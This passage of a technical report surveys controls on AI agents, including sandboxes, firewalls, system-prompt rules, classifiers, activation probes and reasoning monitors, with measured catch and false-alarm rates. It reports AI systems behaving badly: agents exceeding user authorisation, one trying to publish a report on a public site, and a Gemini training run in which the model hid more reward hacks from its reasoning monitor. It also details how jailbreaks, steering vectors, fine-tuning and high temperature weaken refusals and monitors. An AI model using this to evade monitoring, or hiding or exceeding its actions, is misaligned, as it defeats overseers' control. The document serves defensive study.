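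Xiang and colleagues aim to make low-effort attacks on general-purpose agents fail and other attacks require more resources, without promising perfect security. They describe system-level defences as a "skeleton" that determines where rules, learned models and people are each used to make decisions. This approach is reasonable against attackers with limited time and money, but less reassuring against a capable model that can keep trying for hours. The paper covers prompt injection but not sandboxing, so it offers little evidence about sandbox escapes.

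In Anthropic's three products, the standard isolation software held, and the failures came from components that Anthropic had built itself. A new component may never have been attacked, whereas widely used isolation tools have faced years of attacks. In the two most instructive incidents, data left by a route that the agent's permissions allowed, without the agent breaking out of its isolation. Tighter permissions could have prevented both. But this is one company's record, and models are getting better at finding flaws in all kinds of software, including the standard tools.

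Least privilege still limits the damage if an agent escapes its sandbox, unless the escape lets it reach the rest of the data.

### Instructions on the four criteria

Instructions can cover situations that no permission system could describe, but the same instruction may work on one model and fail on another. A user, a prompt injection or the model's own misreading can also easily lead the agent to act against them.

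An auditor can read instructions and compare versions, which is impossible with a rule learned in training. But the text shows only what the developer wanted, and tests are needed to measure how often the model complies. A developer can write or correct an instruction in minutes, but a bad edit reaches users just as fast, as happened with changes to the system prompt of Grok, xAI's chatbot.

### Enforcement on the four criteria

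Enforcement is more robust than instructions because a firewall blocks the same connection regardless of the request's language or which model made it. An agent or attacker can get around enforcement only by misusing something the rules permit or finding a flaw in the software. Enforcement adapts poorly to new kinds of work, which often need access that the existing rules forbid. People who download a model choose their own scaffold, so neither the developer's instructions nor its sandbox constrains them.

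The rules are easy to audit. Anthropic has published the code of Claude Code's sandbox, for example, so outsiders can inspect it. Activity inside a sealed environment, such as Cowork's virtual machine, is harder to monitor. Anthropic has since moved locally installed tools out of the virtual machine, partly because they were difficult to audit there. It also moved out the program that runs the agent's main loop, because a failure in the virtual machine had made the whole product unusable. The agent's commands still run inside the virtual machine.

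Enforcement takes little computing but a lot of design work, and the policies may block legitimate tasks. Repairs can also disrupt work. OpenAI said in July that its stricter controls were slowing research, and Kahn reports that the company paused training for two weeks that month and again in September. The company in the example could probably close a gap in its firewall within a day, but it can't retrieve records that have already left.

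## External monitors: classifiers, probes and readers of reasoning

A monitor can try to judge whether a particular error log identifies a customer, usually by comparing a score with a threshold. A firewall can block every upload to an outside supplier, but it can't make that judgement. The monitor is separate from the model, so the company can replace it without retraining the agent.

### What monitors read and what they can do

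Bengio and colleagues list hardware, prompts, internal computations and outputs as things a monitor can read. For an agent, it helps to separate the output into answers, written reasoning and actions.

| What the monitor reads | What it can detect | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Input | A harmful request or a planted instruction, before the model acts on it | Whether the model will comply |
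| Activations | Signs of a harmful subject while the model is still running | What the agent will do next |
| Answers | Harmful content, often before the answer is complete | What the agent does with its tools |
| Written reasoning | A stated intention behind actions that look harmless | Intentions the model doesn't write down |
| Actions | A harmful tool call, whatever led to it | Why the agent made the call |

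A system can respond to a monitor's verdict by logging it, alerting a person, blocking one action, pausing the whole run or warning the agent. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a probe that scans web pages, files and other tool results for prompt injections. If the probe flags a result, the scaffold still passes it to the agent but adds a warning to treat it as suspect.

A monitor that blocks actions has to be fast because it must finish checking each action before the action runs. One that only writes to a log can be slow and thorough, but damage such as the loss of customer records may occur before anyone reads the log.

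### Training a text classifier

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) built text classifiers to stop Anthropic's models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They began with a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden subjects. For example, explaining high-school chemistry is permitted, and acquiring restricted chemicals is forbidden.

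A model without the usual training to refuse then wrote requests and answers on both kinds of subject. The researchers translated and paraphrased these examples, added simulated attacks and a pool of harmless conversations, and fine-tuned a language model to separate harmful from harmless text. The classifier for answers gives a new score after every token, estimating whether the complete answer will be harmful, so the software can cut off an answer partway through.

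### Training an activation probe

A probe does the same job with far less computation, because the main model has already produced the activations it reads. The simplest kind, a linear probe, turns an activation $h$ into a probability of harm:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ on labelled examples and leaves the model's own weights unchanged. With $w = (1, -2)$ and $b = -1$, an activation of $(4, 1)$ gives a score of 1, or a 73% probability. An activation of $(1, 1)$ gives $-2$, or 12%.

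The probe scores every token, and the developer has to combine the scores. Suppose a prompt of 1,000 tokens contains a harmful passage of ten tokens that score 5 each, and the rest score $-1$. The average is $-0.94$, so the probe misses the passage. Taking the highest score would catch it, but would also flag a harmless prompt in which one token happened to score 5 and the rest $-1$. Averaging over each run of ten tokens and taking the highest average handles both cases, giving 5 for the harmful prompt and $-0.4$ for the harmless one.

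*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. On very long prompts, a linear probe that averaged over all tokens missed 99% of attacks. A probe that used only the highest-scoring tokens missed none but flagged 44% of harmless prompts. The probe they selected, which uses ten-token windows, missed 3% of attacks and flagged 1.2% of harmless prompts. The three probes differed in other ways too, so the windows may not account for the whole improvement.

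### Setting the threshold

A lower threshold catches more harm but causes more false alarms. Sharma and colleagues set limits on false alarms, such as an increase of at most half a percentage point on one set of ordinary conversations, and chose the thresholds that caught the most attacks within those limits. Kramár and colleagues instead weighted false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks, so they would accept up to ten extra percentage points of missed attacks to avoid one point of false alarms.

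Attacks are rare, which makes this less reckless than it may look. Suppose agents take 10 million actions, of which 100 are harmful (both figures are invented). A monitor with the error rates of Claude Code's auto mode would catch 83% of the harmful actions and wrongly flag 0.4% of the harmless ones.

| | Harmful actions | Harmless actions |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 83 | About 40,000 |
| Not flagged | 17 | About 9,960,000 |

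Only one flag in about 480 is correct. In general, if a share $\pi$ of actions is harmful, the share of flags that are correct, called precision, is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi \cdot \text{TPR}}{\pi \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-\pi)\cdot \text{FPR}}$$

where TPR is the share of harmful actions the monitor catches and FPR is the share of harmless ones it flags. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) uses the term base-rate fallacy for the way rare events make an apparently accurate detector produce mostly false alarms.

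Published tests often understate the share of a detector's alerts that would be false in use, because their data contain so many attacks. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, examined eleven evaluations and found that attacks or anomalies made up 16 to 86% of the test samples. They then tested a detector that gave a hijacked session a higher score than a harmless one 88% of the time. If 2% of sessions were hijacked, it would raise about 12 false alerts for every true one. In the test data of *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), 87% of the agents' runs had failed, and at least 97% of the flags were correct. If 1% of runs failed, about 6% of the flags would be correct.

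The same paper recommends setting the threshold by how many alerts a team can handle. If the company's agents take 20,000 actions a day and its staff can investigate ten alerts a day, the false-alarm rate can be at most 0.05%. The staff then have to accept whatever catch rate the monitor achieves at that threshold.

### A cheap first stage and a stronger second one

Many monitors run in two stages. A cheap classifier checks everything, and a more expensive one checks only what the first has flagged. In Claude Code, the first stage answers yes or no in a single token, with instructions to err towards blocking. The second stage gets the same material but reasons before it answers. Here is what Anthropic's measured rates would mean for the invented 10 million actions:

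| | Harmful actions flagged, of 100 | Harmless actions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 93 | About 850,000 |
| Both stages | 83 | About 40,000 |

The second stage, which reasons slowly, runs on only 8.5% of actions and clears about 95% of the false alarms, but it also releases ten harmful actions that the first stage had flagged. It cannot catch the seven harmful actions that the first stage passed, so a first stage should flag too much rather than too little.

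Forty thousand false alarms are still far too many for people to investigate. A third stage would have to dismiss 99.8% of them, without losing any of the 83 real alarms, to get down to one false alarm for each real one. Using two stages mostly saves computation and only partly solves the base-rate problem.

The remaining false alarms are tolerable in Claude Code because most never reach a person. The scaffold returns the refusal and the reason to the agent, which usually finds another way to do the task. The scaffold turns to the user only after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. A false alarm therefore usually leads only to a retry, whereas a monitor that sent every flag to an analyst would need a much lower false-alarm rate.

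Kramár and colleagues instead used the second stage, a language model, only for cases where the probe was uncertain. The probe decides alone when its score is very low or very high. When it deferred to Gemini 2.5 Flash on about 8% of prompts, the combination made slightly fewer weighted errors than Flash alone at roughly one-fiftieth of the cost. The margins of error overlap, so the saving is better established than the gain in accuracy.

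### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Sharma and colleagues tested two versions of their classifiers. The strongest evidence for security comes from the prototype, while the evidence for practicality comes from the other version. They invited 405 people to find a universal jailbreak for the prototype, meaning a strategy that works on nearly every question in a subject, and offered up to $15,000 per report. Participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying, and no report got answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model. But the prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on claude.ai, too much for use in a product.

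The updated version used smaller classifiers and covered only chemical weapons. In automated tests, it cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It increased compute use by 23.7% and raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000. *Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic's summary of the work, reports that the rise in refusals was not statistically significant.

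A classifier's flags are useful only if the software that acts on them works correctly. During the prototype test, one report appeared to succeed completely. The classifier had flagged the harmful answers, but a programming error let up to 128 more tokens through after each flag.

### The cheaper successor

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) retested the first-generation design in *Constitutional Classifiers++* and found four jailbreaks that got answers to every test question with at least half the usual detail. One reason was that the original system checked requests and answers separately, and some answers look harmless without the request. They therefore switched to an exchange classifier, which checks each answer together with the conversation that led to it, and then looked for ways to reduce the computation it needed.

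| Design | Computing cost, relative to the first generation | Serious weaknesses found | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two text classifiers in stages | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and text classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

In the final design, a linear probe reads the activations from every layer at every token and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a text classifier. The system then combines the two scores, giving the probe's slightly more weight. The researchers estimate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier takes about 8 billion.

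Each exchange used to train this probe had one label, harmful or harmless, but a harmful exchange can begin innocently. If two exchanges share an opening and only one turns harmful, ordinary training pushes the probe's score on that opening towards 50%. Cunningham and colleagues instead gave the most weight to the tokens with the highest scores, so the probe could keep a low score until something harmful appeared.

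The newer classifiers clearly need much less computation. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the added computation at about 1% of the main model's, compared with 23.7% before. The other improvements are less certain. Anthropic reports an 87% lower refusal rate, comparing 0.05% with the 0.38% from the 2025 paper. The drop is about 32% when measured from the 0.073% that Cunningham and colleagues found for the older design, and two of the intermediate designs refused less than the final one.

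The final design also has the lowest rate of serious weaknesses, but the counts are small. If it were no more secure than the first generation, testers would have about a 12% chance of finding at most one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts. Nobody found a universal jailbreak in the 1,736 hours of testing, but experts working outside the bounty program found some for the two-stage version without a probe, using automated tools and substantial effort.

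### The action classifier in Claude Code

Claude Code's auto mode lets the agent read files and edit the project folder without a check, since developers can review and undo those edits. Most other actions, such as commands and web requests, go to the classifier. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or tool results. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent could not use them to get an action approved, and the results because they might contain prompt injections. Including both also made the classifier worse at detecting overeager actions, in which the agent does more than the user has authorised.

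The 83% catch rate is based on only 52 real cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 91%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For instance, a user who asks the agent to clean up a set of changes hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. The classifier missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside, which are closer to the customer-records rule.

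*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports much worse figures from an independent test, which used tasks where the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope was not. Auto mode missed 81% of the actions that exceeded that scope. The classifier never receives edits in the project folder, which made up more than a third of the actions that changed something. Among the actions it checked, it missed 70% of those that exceeded the scope and blocked 32% of the acceptable ones. Ji and colleagues present these results as reflecting a harder workload, not as contradicting Anthropic's figures. A single catch rate is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the tasks used to measure it.

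For most users, the realistic alternative to a classifier is reviewing commands themselves. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous command among ordinary permission requests. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode's classifier blocked 89%. The testers may have been less careful than usual because the environment was artificial and they had nothing of their own at stake. Their rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 requests, while the classifier's stayed the same.

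The same article reports that none of 720 prompt-injection attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. This is weak evidence about the classifier, because the models resisted nearly all the attacks even without safeguards, when the average success rate was only 0.09%, or about two successes in 2,160 attempts. A test by Apollo Research, a safety company, is more informative. Apollo inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions, and the classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic gave it more context, such as whether a destination was public.

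One action that auto mode blocked inside Anthropic closely resembles the company's problem. After an upload to an internal drive failed, the agent tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site.

### Reading the reasoning, and OpenAI's 20%

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a monitor can read it for signs of a harmful plan. Anthropic considers this a complement to its action classifier. The reasoning may reveal the purpose of an action that looks innocent, and the classifier may still catch an action that breaks a rule when the model hides its intentions. Monitoring the reasoning works only while it stays informative, and OpenAI expects that enough training pressure on the reasoning would make it less informative.

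OpenAI reads reasoning as part of a larger monitoring system, which it expanded after the Hugging Face break-in. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026), classifiers read the activations at every token the model produces. They pass possible problems to automated investigators, which use more computation and examine the agent's actions, its available reasoning and the full sequence of events. For models at least as capable as OpenAI's Sol, the system covers all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools. For Astra, a more capable model, it covers every use that involves tools.

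OpenAI estimates that its system needs computation equal to "roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored", and says the share varies substantially between workloads. Anthropic's figure is 1%, but its system checks conversations for a few forbidden subjects, while OpenAI's investigates long series of actions for data theft, sabotage and unauthorised access. OpenAI has not said what share of incidents its system catches, so outsiders cannot judge whether the extra computation is justified.

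The system is also too slow to stop a single quick action. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of the monitoring system flagging a problem. If the problem looks like a violation of a critical security boundary, staff then have another 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false before they are expected to pause the work. That could interrupt an intrusion that takes hours, but an agent can upload a customer database in much less time.

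### What the record leaves out

Suppose the company's agent sends `error.log` to the supplier, and a monitor like the one in Claude Code approves it. The record would contain the engineer's request, the upload command and the verdict, but not the text of the log, because the monitor never received it. An auditor could confirm that the monitor was on and approved the upload, but not whether a customer's name left the network. Giving the monitor the file would fix this, but it would also expose the monitor to any instructions a stranger had planted there, and actions that skip the monitor would still leave no verdict.

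Anthropic prefers to inspect tool results before the agent reads them, even though this adds delay, because a successful prompt injection may not show up in the logs.

A monitor's decisions are also hard to explain. Anyone can read a constitution, but the classifier trained from it may not follow it exactly. Probes are even harder to explain. *GateWatch* (2026) notes that ordinary probes use too many activation values for their decisions to be easily interpreted, and the most accurate probe in its comparison had no readable rule. A second stage that reasons in words at least provides an explanation, though it may not be accurate.

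A log with no alerts could mean that no forbidden actions occurred or that the monitor missed them. An auditor can test the monitor by planting harmless imitations of a forbidden action, such as an attempt to upload fake customer records, and counting how many it flags.

### Unfamiliar tools, determined attackers and the cost of false alarms

Monitors that learn from examples can fail badly when conditions change. Abbasi and colleagues trained several detectors on one collection of agent sessions and tested them on another, where none did better than chance. A language model trained on neither collection, and told only to check whether each action served the user's request, ranked a hijacked session above a harmless one 93% of the time. But if 2% of sessions were hijacked, only about one in ten of its alerts would be correct. A company should retest its monitor whenever it gives its agent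 a new tool.

Determined attackers can still evade both probes and language models. Google's selected probe missed 2.4% of attacks that used known jailbreaks, but 42% of those that another model had rewritten to get past safeguards. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 8.7% of the first group and 21% of the second. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

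Users of a hosted model can't remove the provider's monitors, as people who download a model can, but they can often turn off the monitors in a product. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission checks, according to Anthropic's figures from before auto mode became the default. An agent that can change the monitor's settings is also a risk, so the company should run the monitor under an account the agent can't use. Claude Code's default rules also require the classifier to block changes to the agent's own permissions.

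The computing overhead can be as low as 1%. False alarms are often the bigger problem, and they mainly affect people whose legitimate work resembles the forbidden kind. As a classifier, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 0.3% of ordinary prompts but 14% of harmless ones about cybersecurity. Google's probe wrongly flagged 0.7% and 6.7%, respectively. In the company's case, the engineers who debug customer accounts would get most of the false alarms and have the strongest reason to ask for the monitor to be switched off.

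## Cases in which a change at one point undid a control at another

A change in one part of the system can undo a control in another, often without anyone noticing. By contrast, if the company switches off its monitor because of false alarms, everyone involved knows the control is gone.

### Removing, neutralising and blinding a control

An engineer who deletes a steering hook removes a control, and anyone who compares the running system with the approved configuration will find that the hook is missing.

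A change neutralises a control if the control stays in place but loses its effect. Suppose the company's system prompt forbids uploads of customer records, and the company switches to a new model that follows this instruction less reliably. The instruction is still in the prompt, so the company couldn't detect the problem by reading the prompt and would have to test what the agent does.

A change can undo a control by removing information the control needs. Suppose a monitor searches outgoing files for customers' names, and an engineer sets the agent to compress files before sending them. The monitor still runs on every upload, but it can't detect names in compressed data. It would log fewer alerts, which could look like an improvement.

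All three can be partial, and most of the measured cases are.

### Refusals after further fine-tuning

In 2023, Qi and colleagues showed that fine-tuning can weaken a model's trained refusals even when the person doing it doesn't intend to. The refusals and the later change are both in the weights, but different people may be responsible for them. For example, a developer might train the refusals, and a customer might then weaken them by fine-tuning the model to be a better billing assistant.

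Evidence from 2026 suggests that ordinary fine-tuning need not weaken refusals. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* tested this on five open-weight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters by fine-tuning every weight on a general collection of questions and answers. The average refusal rate on 100 harmful requests was 90% before fine-tuning and 94% after. About one in 1,000 of the training answers was a refusal, which may have helped, but the study did not vary that share. The agents that kept 84% of their safety gains through later training for helpfulness are further evidence that refusals can survive fine-tuning.

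Safeguards are much weaker against deliberate attempts to remove them. Anyone with unrestricted access to a model's weights can still train its refusals away. Filtering the training data does little to protect behaviors such as refusal. A company that offers fine-tuning on its own servers is in a better position, because it can test each customer's model before making it available.

### Refusals when written reasoning is on

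Refusals can also weaken when a developer has a model write out its reasoning before it answers. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models*, studied open-weight models that can do this. Three models from the DeepSeek-R1 series refused harmful requests well with reasoning switched off but poorly with it switched on. Each model's weights were the same in both cases, so switching reasoning on had suppressed refusals that the model could still produce with it off.

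The researchers fixed this by training the models to decide whether to refuse before they start reasoning. They first trained a small classifier to imitate the refusals of a safer model, which could be the same model with its reasoning off. They then fine-tuned the reasoning model so that its activations, averaged over the prompt, predicted the classifier's output. A small extra component made that prediction during training, and the researchers removed it afterwards, so the model needs no extra computation to run.

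Against one kind of jailbreak, six unrepaired models failed to refuse 44 to 69% of the time, while the repaired models did so 0 to 3.7% of the time. Other people had prepared the attacks in advance, so the figures are weak evidence of how well the repair would work against an attacker who adapts to it.

### Steering for one trait can change refusals

A developer who adds a steering vector to change a model's tone may also change how often it refuses. Li, Fastowski and colleagues measured this in six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters (*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, March 2026). They used vectors for traits such as openness, sycophancy and hallucination, none meant to affect refusals, and tested the steered models on harmful requests.

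Depending on the trait, steering raised the success rate of jailbreaks by up to 57 percentage points or lowered it by up to 50. Without a jailbreak, the changes were typically under 15 points. As one might expect, steering towards openness or sycophancy generally made the models more compliant. Steering towards coordinating with other AI systems reduced successful attacks, which is counterintuitive.

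Li and colleagues attribute these effects to overlap between directions. They measured the cosine similarity between each steering vector and the model's refusal direction. In the five larger models, vectors that pointed away from refusal made attacks more successful, and the similarity accounted for at least 85% of the variation between vectors. The smallest model showed no such relationship. These figures cover only the type of attack that gave the clearest results.

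The same overlap mattered more in larger models. In the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, a cosine 0.1 lower was associated with 19 more points of attack success per unit of steering strength, compared with fewer than 4 in a 7-billion-parameter Llama model.

An obvious repair is to subtract the overlapping part from the vector before using it. This reduced the effect on attacks by only about 15 to 25% in the larger models and 11% in the smallest. The rest of the effect may survive because later layers can turn what remains of the vector into a change in refusal. For example, suppose the first number of an activation represents refusal and the steering vector is $(-3, 4)$. Removing the overlap leaves $(0, 4)$. If a later layer subtracts three times the second number from the first, the original vector lowers refusal by $3 + 12 = 15$, and the repaired one still lowers it by 12, a reduction of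 only 20% in the effect.

Li and colleagues offer two possible explanations: this kind of later interaction, and refusal depending on several directions, of which they removed only one. Overlap with the refusal direction is therefore a useful warning sign, but removing it is a poor fix. Ong and colleagues also found that vectors with little similarity to the refusal direction could still change refusals.

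How a developer obtains the vector can also cause problems. Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on insecure code, then computed a vector from the difference between its activations and the original model's. The original model had refused almost all harmful requests, but with the vector added it gave harmful answers in all 16 categories they tested. On both benchmarks, the steered model gave coherent harmful answers more often than the fine-tuned one did. Its answers also contained less stray code, so a reader would have fewer clues that something was wrong.

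Cao and colleagues also cite a 2026 study in which vectors for following an output format such as JSON made jailbreaks more successful. A vector from harmless data may therefore weaken refusals too, though perhaps much less than one from insecure code, which researchers already knew could cause broad misalignment. If the company adds a vector to make its agent more candid about uncertainty, it should rerun its refusal tests as well as its candour tests.

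### What temperature does to a refusal

Sampling settings can make a model refuse less often without changing its weights or activations. Suppose an answer can start with only two tokens, one that begins a refusal and one that begins a compliant answer, and the refusal token's logit is higher by 4. At a temperature of 1, the model starts a refusal 98.2% of the time. Raising the temperature to 2 reduces the gap to 2, and the model then starts a refusal 88.1% of the time.

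At ordinary temperatures, sampling seems mainly to make a model's responses to harmful requests inconsistent. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) gave 876 harmful requests to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model responded to every request 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures from 0 to 1. A judge model classified each response as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18 to 28% of requests drew responses in more than one category.

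The models were not more compliant at higher temperatures, though. Full compliance was lowest, at 3.0%, at a temperature of 1, perhaps because some answers were less coherent. Even at a temperature of 0, 5 to 12% of requests got different classifications, partly because of small numerical differences in the hardware and partly because the judge was inconsistent. Classifications were by far the least stable for requests to reproduce copyrighted text and the most stable for requests about self-harm, which suggests that models are inconsistent mainly where their training gave no clear guidance.

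The inconsistency matters to someone testing a model even if the average doesn't change. On the Llama model, a single answer matched the majority verdict 98.7% of the time at temperature 0, but only 90.3% of the time at temperature 1. A developer who tests refusals at 0 and sells a product that runs at 1 has tested a more predictable system than the one customers use.

Models refuse less reliably at higher temperatures. Writers sometimes want high temperatures for more varied text, and newer sampling methods can keep that text coherent by discarding very unlikely tokens. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) tested seven models at temperatures up to 2. At a temperature of 2, the models still refused 91.9% of the requests they had refused at 0.

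The loss looks worse if someone can ask repeatedly. For 14.5 to 38.2% of the refused requests, depending on the model, at least one of ten samples was a coherent answer that didn't refuse. If each sample had an independent 8.1% chance of failing, the figure would be about 57%. Part of the gap exists because some failures were incoherent text. Some requests are also probably much more vulnerable than others, as with repeated prompt injections.

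### Refusal-gated decoding as a repair

Howard and colleagues' repair keeps the temperature high for ordinary requests and protects only the refusals. The software first generates a few tokens by always choosing the most likely one. After each token, it compares the text with a list of ways that model begins a refusal. The token "I" could still lead to "I can't help with that", so the check continues. If the next token is "recommend", the text no longer matches any refusal on the list, so the software discards it and samples a new answer at the high temperature. If the text keeps matching a refusal until it ends, the user receives that refusal.

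This raised the share of refusals preserved at a temperature of 2 from 91.9% to 98.3%. The share of refused requests with at least one coherent non-refusal in ten samples fell to between 1.5% and 11.9%. The check added 2.2% to 4.3% to the typical time for a request that the model didn't refuse. A variant first uses a probe to read the activations at the end of the prompt and skips the check when the probe is confident, which cuts the added time to 0.5% or less.

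Two classifiers that screened the prompt preserved about as many refusals as refusal-gated decoding, but they also sent many harmless requests to low-temperature decoding. In one test, they sent up to 77% of the harmless requests that the model would have answered. Refusal-gated decoding kept at least 98.1% of such requests at high temperature, so it gives up little of the variety that the developer wanted.

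The method's main weakness is its list of refusal openings. For one Qwen model, the check missed about 20% of refusals, mostly because they began with wording that wasn't on the list. Only about a fifth of the missed refusals turned into compliance, because the model usually refused again at the high temperature.

The repair also can't correct mistakes the model makes at a temperature of 0. It adds no protection against harmful requests that the model would comply with at that setting, and it preserves needless refusals of harmless ones.

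### Saved edits that persist without working

In August 2026, *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* tested whether an activation edit saved into the weights keeps working after further training. The researchers made two kinds of edit to the five models above. One removed refusals, which are easy to measure, and the other made answers shorter. They then trained each edited model in two ways: supervised fine-tuning on the general questions and answers, and reinforcement learning with a reward model that gave harmful answers low scores.

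| Average over five models | Original | After the edit | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate on harmful requests | 90% | 6% | 61% | 7% |
| Length of answers, in tokens | 108 | 61 | 69 | 59 |

In the refusal experiment, the later training restored a safeguard instead of weakening one. But the experiment tests how well a saved edit lasts, and a developer might equally use such an edit to make a model safer.

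To compare models, the researchers calculated how much of an edit's effect survived:

$$P = \frac{\text{original} - \text{after training}}{\text{original} - \text{after the edit}}$$

For example, Qwen3 originally refused 99% of harmful requests, then 12% after the edit and 86% after fine-tuning. The surviving share of the edit's effect is $(99 - 86)/(99 - 12)$, or 15%. A share above 100% means fine-tuning strengthened the effect, and one below zero means it moved the behaviour back past its starting point.

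| Model | Removal of refusals surviving fine-tuning | Shorter answers surviving fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 38% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 47% | 118% |
| Llama 3, 8B | 56% | 122% |
| Qwen3, 14B | 15% | 29% |
| SOLAR, 10.7B | −4% | −3% |

The edit that removed refusals lost an average of 69% of its effect in fine-tuning but only 2% in reinforcement learning. The fine-tuning data contained explicit refusals and almost nothing that specifically encouraged long answers, which fits the paper's explanation that an edit loses its effect when training encourages the opposite behavior. The two training methods used different data, so the results don't show that reinforcement learning generally preserves edits better.

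The researchers also saved the refusal edit in two ways. They removed the refusal direction completely in the Llama models, and by varying amounts at different layers in the other two. The complete removal survived better, but differences between the models may explain that. For shorter answers, the researchers used the same type of edit in all five models, and again the Llama models kept the effect while the other two lost most or all of it.

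The edit itself stayed almost intact even when the behaviour returned, which was the most surprising result. For example, suppose the weights that write to the refusal direction are $(3, 4)$, so that an input $(z_1, z_2)$ adds $3z_1 + 4z_2$ to refusal. The edit sets them to $(0, 0)$, and fine-tuning then changes them to $(0.4, -0.3)$. These new weights are perpendicular to $(3, 4)$, so none of the original pattern has come back, but the model can write to the refusal direction again in response to a different combination of inputs.

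Something similar happened in the real models. Fine-tuning changed the weights 2.9 times as much along the edited direction as along a random one, but the change was nearly perpendicular to the original pattern. Across all 20 training runs, fine-tuning reversed at most 0.79% of any edit. The researchers infer that the behaviour returned through other routes in the model, which they did not trace.

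Fine-tuning had therefore neutralised the edit without removing it. An auditor who checked the weights would find more than 99% of the edit in place and could wrongly conclude that it still worked. Reapplying the edit might not help if refusal no longer depends on that direction, but nobody has tested this. The paper recommends using a hook instead of a saved edit where possible, because the developer can recompute the vector after each round of training.

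### Grok's prompt changes in 2025

Instructions can override tendencies that a model learned in training, as happened twice in 2025 with the version of Grok that replies to posts on X. In May, it began bringing up claims of a genocide of white people in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts. xAI said that someone had bypassed its review process and made an unauthorised change to the bot's prompt, directing it to give a particular response on a political topic. The company promised to publish the bot's prompts, stop employees from changing them without review, and set up a team to monitor its answers around the clock.

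In July, the bot posted antisemitic messages, including praise of Hitler. On July 12, xAI attributed them to an update to the code that runs before the model and said the cause was independent of the underlying language model. The update was active for 16 hours and brought back outdated instructions. One told the bot not to be afraid of offending politically correct people. Another told it to reflect the tone and language of the post it was answering. According to xAI, the second instruction made the bot follow earlier posts in a thread, including extremist ones, instead of answering responsibly or refusing.

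Someone made the May change deliberately and without authorisation, while xAI described the July change as a mistake. The company dealt with both problems by changing the prompt or the code around the model, which supports its claim that the weights were not the cause. It also said it found the harmful instructions in the July case through experiments.

These statements are weaker evidence than a controlled comparison. xAI did not publish how often the bot gave such answers with and without each instruction, so outsiders can't tell how much the model's training limited the instructions' effect. Another model might have resisted the same prompt better, given how differently models responded to a single instruction in Vishwarupe and colleagues' tests.

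Developers can learn more from the instruction about tone. It sounds like advice on style, so a reviewer looking for dangerous instructions could easily have approved it. The new review process that xAI announced in May did not prevent the July update.

### Google's penalty on written reasoning

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for reward hacking accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. This change to training weakened a control that acts later, a monitor that reads the model's reasoning.

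Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives the measurements from a small run that was "not part of any production model". During training, terms related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features of its solutions that are associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

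Combining these figures gives a rough idea of what a monitor would have missed. Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, and that shortcuts increased by 26%, as suspicious features did.

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts taken | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |

The model was taking more shortcuts, and the number it left unmentioned in its reasoning rose about fourfold. Counting only the shortcuts mentioned in the reasoning would have shown a fall of about 10%, and counting suspicious words would have shown a fall of 61%.

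The penalty is a likely cause because Google also examined a comparable run in which the reasoning was hidden from the part of the process that assigned the penalty. In that run, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start. The comparison covers only one pair of runs, but the result matches OpenAI's expectation that training pressure on reasoning makes it less informative.

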